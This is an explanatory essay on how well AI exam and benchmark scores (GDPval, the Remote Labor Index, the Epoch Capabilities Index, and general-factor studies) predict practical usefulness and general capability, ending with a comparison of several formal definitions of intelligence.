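Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant often did not include it in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while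 the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. Exam questions do not test this skill because they already list the important symptoms. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which is a cheaper way to test conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

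The researchers also scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions and found that these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. This finding is weaker than it looks because 236 questions, spread evenly, would give only about 24 per scenario, so each score could easily be off by eight points or more through luck. Three models are also too few to show whether models with better exam results make better assistants. The participants were acting out an illness they did not have. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence of that.

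### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list and the relevant international standards.

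For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess from the style. The best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

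A model can do well in this comparison and still save little time, because someone has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose that the expert reviews one attempt and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes and produced acceptable work 39% of the time, so the average time per task was

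4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That saves 44 minutes, or 11%. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have taken an hour longer than working alone. On the same assumptions, a model whose work was acceptable 74% of the time would cut the total to about 220 minutes.

These estimates do not include the cost of serious mistakes. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If it failed 61% of the time, about 2% of all its answers were catastrophic. A company might accept this rate for first drafts of sales presentations but not for medical diagnoses.

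Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in the same month (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It tests models on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, many of them in design, architecture, video or sound. Brand and Burnham put the average project at 29 hours of human work, while Scale AI, which helped build the test, gives a median of about 11.5 hours, so a few long projects raise the average. A model succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

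At launch, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

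Some of the early rise came from changes to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Brand and Burnham write that the first models had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. These changes are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but they make the 2.5% a poor baseline for how much the models themselves improved.

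### Research questions without a known answer

The freelance projects came with a brief from a client, but researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, web access and separate funds for experiments.

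One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, rented and repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

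The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. Both began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both papers were over the page limit.

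This is a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the 2023 essay, also co-wrote the new study, and its result fits a view they already held. But Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and much of the other evidence. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, also had similar results. The study does not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

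### Why these tests disagree

| Test | Human time per task | Material supplied | Judge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Only what is needed | Experts in the occupation | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours on average | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | An AI with a marking scheme | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | Only what is needed | Human evaluators | 41.3% (November 2026) |
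| Kirgis and colleagues | Months | A research question | The original authors | Neither paper accepted |

APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also review, tests models on tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks are shorter than GDPval's, yet the best score in February was much lower, so length alone can't explain why models do badly. The score is probably lower partly because the model has to find the right files among unrelated ones. The professionals who wrote the tasks also revised them to make them harder for models.

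Missing context can lower scores on GDPval too. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions by more than half, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. An employee would usually know these things from earlier work or could ask a colleague. None of the three benchmarks lets a model ask the client a question. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would show that people can delegate isolated tasks to AI, not that it can take over whole jobs.

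The choice of judge can matter just as much. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was meant to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI judges are not good at using the software needed to do that. Human experts also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two experts reached the same verdict 71% of the time.

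Exams and professional work also differ in how much failure they tolerate. A candidate can pass the bar exam while getting many questions wrong, but a client who needs a contract needs that particular contract to be right. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how requiring a higher success rate affects the length of task a model can handle. It measures length by the time skilled people take to do the task, and most of its tasks are in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

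Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and that its odds of success halve whenever the task takes twice as long:

| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 2.4 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |

The same model can do tasks that take a person four hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but only one-hour tasks if it has to succeed 80% of the time. At 99%, it can only do tasks that take a person a couple of minutes. The exact figures depend on how the success rate is assumed to fall as tasks get longer, but a stricter standard always shortens the tasks it can do.

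Measuring a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. On GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time taken by the freelancer increased. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of work.

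### The case for taking exam scores seriously

Exam scores and usefulness have risen together. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, and later OpenAI models have scored steadily higher on GDPval, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. GPT-4's exam results in 2023 were a broadly accurate sign that language models would soon do useful professional work, even if the 90th-percentile estimate of its bar exam performance was too high.

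The improvement has also been broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that ability mostly rose gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. They included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result does not extend to physical work or to jobs as a whole.

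Models are also improving on work that nobody designed as a benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt, one researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements in the marking scheme. The two attempts used different tasks, so comparing them does not give a precise rate of improvement. A model can also meet 65% of the requirements without finishing 65% of the tasks.

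This is good evidence that exam scores and usefulness are related over time. It is weaker evidence that an exam measures the skills that make a model useful, because nearly every measure of language models has risen since 2023, and any two measures that rise over the same period will be correlated. Comparing models of the same age would be a better test, but medical exams no longer distinguish well between the leading models, which all score close to the maximum. By contrast, the top two models on the Remote Labor Index were 20 points apart in November.

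## Does skill at one task come with skill at others?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone with strong verbal skills is likely to have a better than average memory. This pattern is one reason an employer can learn something from an exam about skills it doesn't test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

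Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. In people, it usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

Take three tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory, where every pair has a correlation of 0.6. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread), which makes the total variance 3. A method called principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. Here it gives the tests equal weights, because they are interchangeable. The variance of a plain sum is 3 for the tests themselves plus 2 × 0.6 for each of the three pairs:

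3 + 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 6.6.

The method uses weights of 1/√3 instead of 1, so that their squares add up to 1, which divides the variance by 3. Statisticians call the result, 2.2, the eigenvalue of the first component, and it is 73% of the total variance of 3. If the tests had been unrelated, the eigenvalue would have been 1 and the share 33%.

The 73% overstates what the tests have in common, because the sum also includes variation specific to each test. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes that variation. If a single factor produced all three correlations, it would account for 60% of the variance, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

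Neither method can show that a general ability exists. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the debate back to the psychologists Charles Spearman, who believed in such an ability, and Godfrey Thomson, who did not. Thomson proposed instead that the mind has many small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on a large sample of them. If every test used a random 60% of these abilities, any two tests would overlap enough to correlate at 0.6. The analysis would find the same first component, with the same 73%, even though no ability was general.

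### Testing models as if they were people

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, much as psychologists analyse people's scores on mental tests. The models included several sizes of GPT-3, but not GPT-4. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56, a little higher than in people.

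Their analysis supported three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text, and together the three accounted for 82% of the variance. Reasoning and comprehension had a correlation of 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). A single ability behind all the scores would not easily explain why the same training went with better reasoning and worse text prediction.

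The study covered only 29 models, many of them versions of one another. The three-factor model fitted the data rather badly, but a second method, better suited to small samples, sorted most of the tasks into similar groups.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on their 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, a larger share than in people.

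Part of the difference comes from the tests. A language model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests give more reliable scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than in a good human test battery. None covered spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. A model that handled that format badly would have done badly on all nine, however much it knew about law or history. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because of the missing spatial tests. They also leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired expertise.

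More recent models show a similar pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses 19 models' results on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and finds that the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. But in a wider comparison, the correlation between HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04. The paper included correlations based on as few as five models, so this low figure may be a fluke.

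### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad capability that is useful for many tasks.

The index solves a practical problem. Benchmarks from 2023 are too easy for the models of 2026, and new benchmarks would have been hopeless for the models of 2023, so no single test can compare the two. Models from the years between have taken both kinds, though, and a statistical model can use them as a bridge. It gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score is

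1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. Here are the expected scores on two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

The easier benchmark separates the first two models well, and the harder one separates the last two. The statistical model needs no other information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, notes that the method does not use release dates or the computing power that went into each model.

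The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. Its values for some well-known models are:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1–117.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
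| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Fable 5 had the highest score of any model released by the start of August 2026, but the intervals for the last three models overlap so much that their order means little. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year.

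The ECI cannot show whether models have a general ability, because it assumes one. The method would give each model a single number even if skill at mathematics and skill at law were unrelated. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and a model can do better on one of these than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and benchmarks contain few of those.

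### Bigger models do better at everything

Children's vocabulary and running speed both improve between the ages of 6 and 16. In a group spanning those ages, the children who know more words will usually be the faster runners, but this doesn't show that a single ability produces both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation would probably almost disappear.

Language models may be like the mixed group, with size in place of age. Here are four invented models:

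| Model | Law score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 30 | 40 |
| Small B | 40 | 30 |
| Large A | 80 | 90 |
| Large B | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, law and coding scores have a correlation of 0.92. But between two models of the same size, the one better at law is worse at coding.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size is a problem for the studies described above, because their methods were designed for people and don't account for it. The general factor they extract is therefore often little more than a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant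 factor disappeared.

Model size seems to explain only part of the differences in general ability, at least in Ilić and Gignac's sample. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, explaining 29% of its variance. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises this to about 35%. Much of the rest could come from the amount and quality of the training data, and from better training methods in newer models. Burnell and colleagues found almost no link between the amount of training text and any of their three abilities. But the models for which they knew the amount had all trained on between 180 and 400 billion tokens, so there was little variation in which to detect a link.

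If size, data and date together explained the whole correlation, it would be a mistake to say that models have a single underlying ability. But the usual way of improving a language model would still make it better at law, medicine and programming together, whereas years of work on Deep Blue made it better only at chess.

Dhar and colleagues think researchers should stop looking for a hidden ability. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks, which requires no theory about what produces the performance. They imagine three engineers who each try to build a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence" and fails because no such thing fits the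 sports' conflicting demands.

The thought experiment is less decisive than they suggest. Their successful robot has learned something that transfers flexibly between sports, and the third engineer could fairly call that athletic intelligence. Their definition is still useful because it makes people state which tasks they mean. A language model is very general across reading and writing tasks, but less so if the list includes predicting protein structures or playing polo.

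### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

A general factor would be useful, even without an agreed explanation, if it let researchers predict how a model will do on tests it has not taken. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a published score. Where the data were complete, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance.

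The researchers then hid some of the known scores and had a program estimate them from the rest. Roughly speaking, if a new model scored about as well as an older one on ten benchmarks, the program estimates a similar score on the eleventh. Half of its estimates were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score.

This is accurate enough to show that different benchmark scores carry much of the same information, but often not accurate enough to choose between two leading models, which may be only a few points apart. Developers also decide which scores to publish, and they have more reason to publish good ones. The program's estimates could be worse for unpublished scores, and nobody can check those estimates. The test also doesn't cover new kinds of task, because the program already had other models' scores on every benchmark it was estimating.

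Two other studies come closer to that harder problem. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that the few factors it extracts from model scores also apply to datasets left out of the analysis, though a single overall rating hides differences in models' mix of skills. Kearns also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks, and the predictions were more accurate after separating model size from ability. This improvement suggests that a general factor alone does not explain the scores.

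A model's score on some tests is a poor guide to its score on others. Dhar and colleagues compared models on abstract visual puzzles, which many researchers treat as tests of intelligence, and on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The model with the higher puzzle score was often not the one people preferred. Their charts cover only a few models, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence, in which scores correlate strongly between tests that resemble school exams and less strongly as the tests become less alike.

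### Why AlphaGo's skill did not spread

AlphaGo can't attempt protein prediction, so its row in a table of scores would be mostly blank, with one entry for Go. It would therefore be misleading to say that skill at Go has a low correlation with skill at predicting proteins. AlphaZero's networks were no broader, since each game needed its own. For the same reason, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) even if it is excellent in its own field.

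Language models are broader because they train on text from the internet, which includes legal arguments, proofs, recipes and computer code. A network that predicts all of it must learn something about each. Researchers also found that they could rewrite many tasks, such as translating or summarising, as a question followed by an answer, so that a language model can attempt them without any change to the network.

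Skill at one task can come with skill at another without causing it. GPT-4 learned law and biology from the same training, and learning law probably did not make it better at biology. If OpenAI had left all the biology out of the training data, a high bar exam score would have been a poor guide to GPT-4's results in biology.

Anthropic has reported something that looks more like transfer. In November 2026, it claimed that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training (quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). In Anthropic's examples, robots the model controlled solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Outsiders can't easily assess this because they don't know how much related material was in the training data.

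### Specialists against general models

In mathematics, a general system caught up with specialised ones within a year. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's general model spends longer reasoning, reached gold-medal standard.

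These results give only a rough comparison of a specialist with a generalist, because they are a year apart and come from different problems, and AlphaProof also contained a language model. Hassabis also says that Deep Think used an approach inspired by AlphaGo and that AlphaProof's success laid a foundation for DeepMind's general models. The engineers seem to have learned how to train for mathematics on a narrow system and then used some of the same ideas in a broad one.

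Robotics may be going the same way. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 did better than most specialized robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. That is striking for a model used mainly for text and code. But at least one specialized system was presumably still ahead, a simulated robot is easier to handle than a real one, and the result comes from the company that sells the model.

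The strongest chess players are still specialist programs such as Stockfish, which examines millions of positions a second. A language model that writes out its reasoning one token at a time cannot examine nearly as many, so chess suits specialists unusually well.

Specialist models have an advantage in predicting protein structure for a different reason. A model trained mainly on text would have to learn from scratch what DeepMind built into AlphaFold's network, and few texts describe the position of each atom in a protein.

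### Calling a specialist

A general model does not need to match a specialist if it can use one. Hassabis suggested this in March 2026 when he called DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized". He thinks fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that can find connections between subjects.

The developer gives the model a written description of each tool and the format for requests. When the model needs a tool, it writes a request in that format, such as the name of a structure predictor followed by a protein's sequence. The harness detects the request, runs the program and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues writing. The specialist program does the calculation, but the model has to decide when to use it, what to request and how to interpret the result.

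Each of those decisions can go wrong. Suppose a chemist asks a general model whether a mutation would damage an enzyme. A good biochemist would choose a tool other than AlphaFold for this question, but the model might run AlphaFold on both versions of the enzyme, get two nearly identical structures and wrongly take this as evidence that the mutation is harmless.

Even with the right tool, a language model can have trouble interpreting the answer. Press and Golubev's models explained a chess program's moves badly, so a language model connected to Stockfish might be a poor chess teacher even though it could beat any human player.

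When a model uses tools, it is therefore important to state whether a claim is about the model alone or the model with its tools. A general model with access to AlphaFold can predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does, and it would be fair to credit the combination with that skill, but the model itself has gained only the ability to call AlphaFold. This approach also requires a good enough specialist system, and for many problems, such as predicting how strongly a new drug will bind to its target, there may not yet be one.

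### The profile is still uneven

A general factor describes how models differ from each other. It does not imply that any one model is equally good at everything. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives results for two models that also attempted the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
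|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 6.3% |

Fable 5 scores higher on both tests, as we would expect if there were a general factor, though it had a larger budget for the freelance projects. But each model does far better on the mathematics than on the projects, while people do better on the projects. Very few people could solve even one Tier 4 problem, but ordinary freelancers had already completed all the projects for paying clients.

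GPT-6 Astra is uneven in a similar way. It has solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, yet it fully completed only 33.2% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. That was the highest score of any model. The documents run to 4,592 pages, with evidence scattered through tables, charts and footnotes, and a task counts only if the answer meets all of the experts' criteria. Under this strict rule, a model that met each criterion 91% of the time would fully complete only 32% of tasks with 12 independent criteria. But even one missed exclusion can make a contract summary useless to someone relying on it.

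Astra's improvements over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were uneven too. Artificial Analysis found that Astra was about 90 Elo points better at long office tasks, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons. Its analysis had improved, but its presentation had got worse, and Sol still led every other model on presentation. Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems, but on a test of factual knowledge, when it could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of saying that it did not know. Sol's hallucination rate, measured the same way, was 92%.

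## What would a test of general capability have to measure?

GPT-6 Astra is much better at some tasks than at others. To say how capable it is in general, someone has to decide which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, and whether to measure how well a system does a task or how quickly it learns to do it. Four well-known definitions differ on these points, and they lead to different assessments of AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GPT-4.

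### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. Go is an environment, and so is a maze with food in it. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. Since there are infinitely many of these, they cannot all have equal weight, so simpler ones get more:

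Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K despite its length, because a short program can print it.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on it. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

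Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Less simple | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complicated | 1/16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.0625 | 0.219 |

The specialist performs perfectly in the complicated environment, but its total is less than a third of the generalist's. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue as an example of such a specialist and rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of the rewards from each action and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. AlphaGo and AlphaFold rank near the bottom for the same reason. GPT-4 should do much better than either, since it can attempt any environment that someone describes to it in text.

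Nobody can calculate by how much, because no program can compute K for every environment. A real test could only use a finite sample of environments. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure K. *Universal Intelligence* leaves open whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

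The weighting also means that any particular complicated environment hardly counts, even one that people care about, such as law or medicine. If the shortest description of Go took only 100 bits, about as much as 12 typed characters, its weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one part in a million trillion trillion. Perfect play would then add less to the total than a tiny improvement in the simplest environments. Complicated environments do matter as a group, because there are so many of them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

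### How much practice a skill takes

A program can become highly skilled while being very bad at learning. For example, it could store every situation it encounters with the right response, then handle each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. A computer can generate as many video game situations as this program needs to play well, but the program will be no better at learning the next game.

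*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can produce skill at a task by using unlimited training data or by building in knowledge of the task. Its example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. The system could also play only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

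Chollet, who was then at Google, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. For each task, the measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

which he averages over a range of tasks, giving more weight to those that people value. Priors are the part of the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the useful new information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the solution has to go far beyond what the system started with and what worked in practice.

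Here are three invented learners that end up equally good at the same task:

| Learner | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program with the solution built in scores zero because its developers did all the learning. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs.

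In Chollet's terms, a trained Go network has skill, and any intelligence is in the procedure that trained it. AlphaGo Zero's procedure used 4.9 million games in its first three days. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. This comparison slightly understates the program's efficiency, because people start with a sense of space and objects, while AlphaGo Zero started with the rules. AlphaFold also needed a great deal of both training data and prior knowledge. It learned from decades of protein structures determined in laboratories, and DeepMind built some geometry into the network. GPT-4 trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a conversation, which is the kind of learning Chollet wants to measure.

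*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Efficiency doesn't matter for some purposes, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, as it is for a biologist who only wants a protein's structure from AlphaFold.

### Breadth and depth

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Morris and her colleagues proposed in 2023, rates a system's performance and generality separately. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" general system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system must outperform everyone.

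The framework classes both AlphaGo and AlphaFold as narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), in its version of the table, rates AlphaGo as "virtuoso" and AlphaFold as "superhuman". The framework compares systems only with people, and AlphaFold predicts structures from sequences better than the most capable scientists can, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). AlphaFold therefore ranks higher, even though AlphaGo beat a champion and AlphaFold falls short of good experiments. GPT-4 belongs in the general column at the lowest level, "emerging", because no general system had yet reached "competent".

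These levels are easier to understand than a sum over infinitely many environments, but they depend on the choice of comparison group. On the bar exam alone, GPT-4 would rate as expert if the 90th percentile were right, competent at the 68th percentile of July candidates, and below competent at the 45th percentile of people who passed. The framework also needs a list of tasks, since otherwise no one can say how well a system does at "most" of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, proposes a taxonomy of human mental abilities to fill this gap.

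Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already made a list of this kind. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. It has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points:

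| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

AlphaGo and AlphaFold would presumably score at or near zero, since neither can attempt the tests. GPT-4 scored 8 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning about new problems, which is consistent with the suspicion that its exam results depended heavily on its training data.

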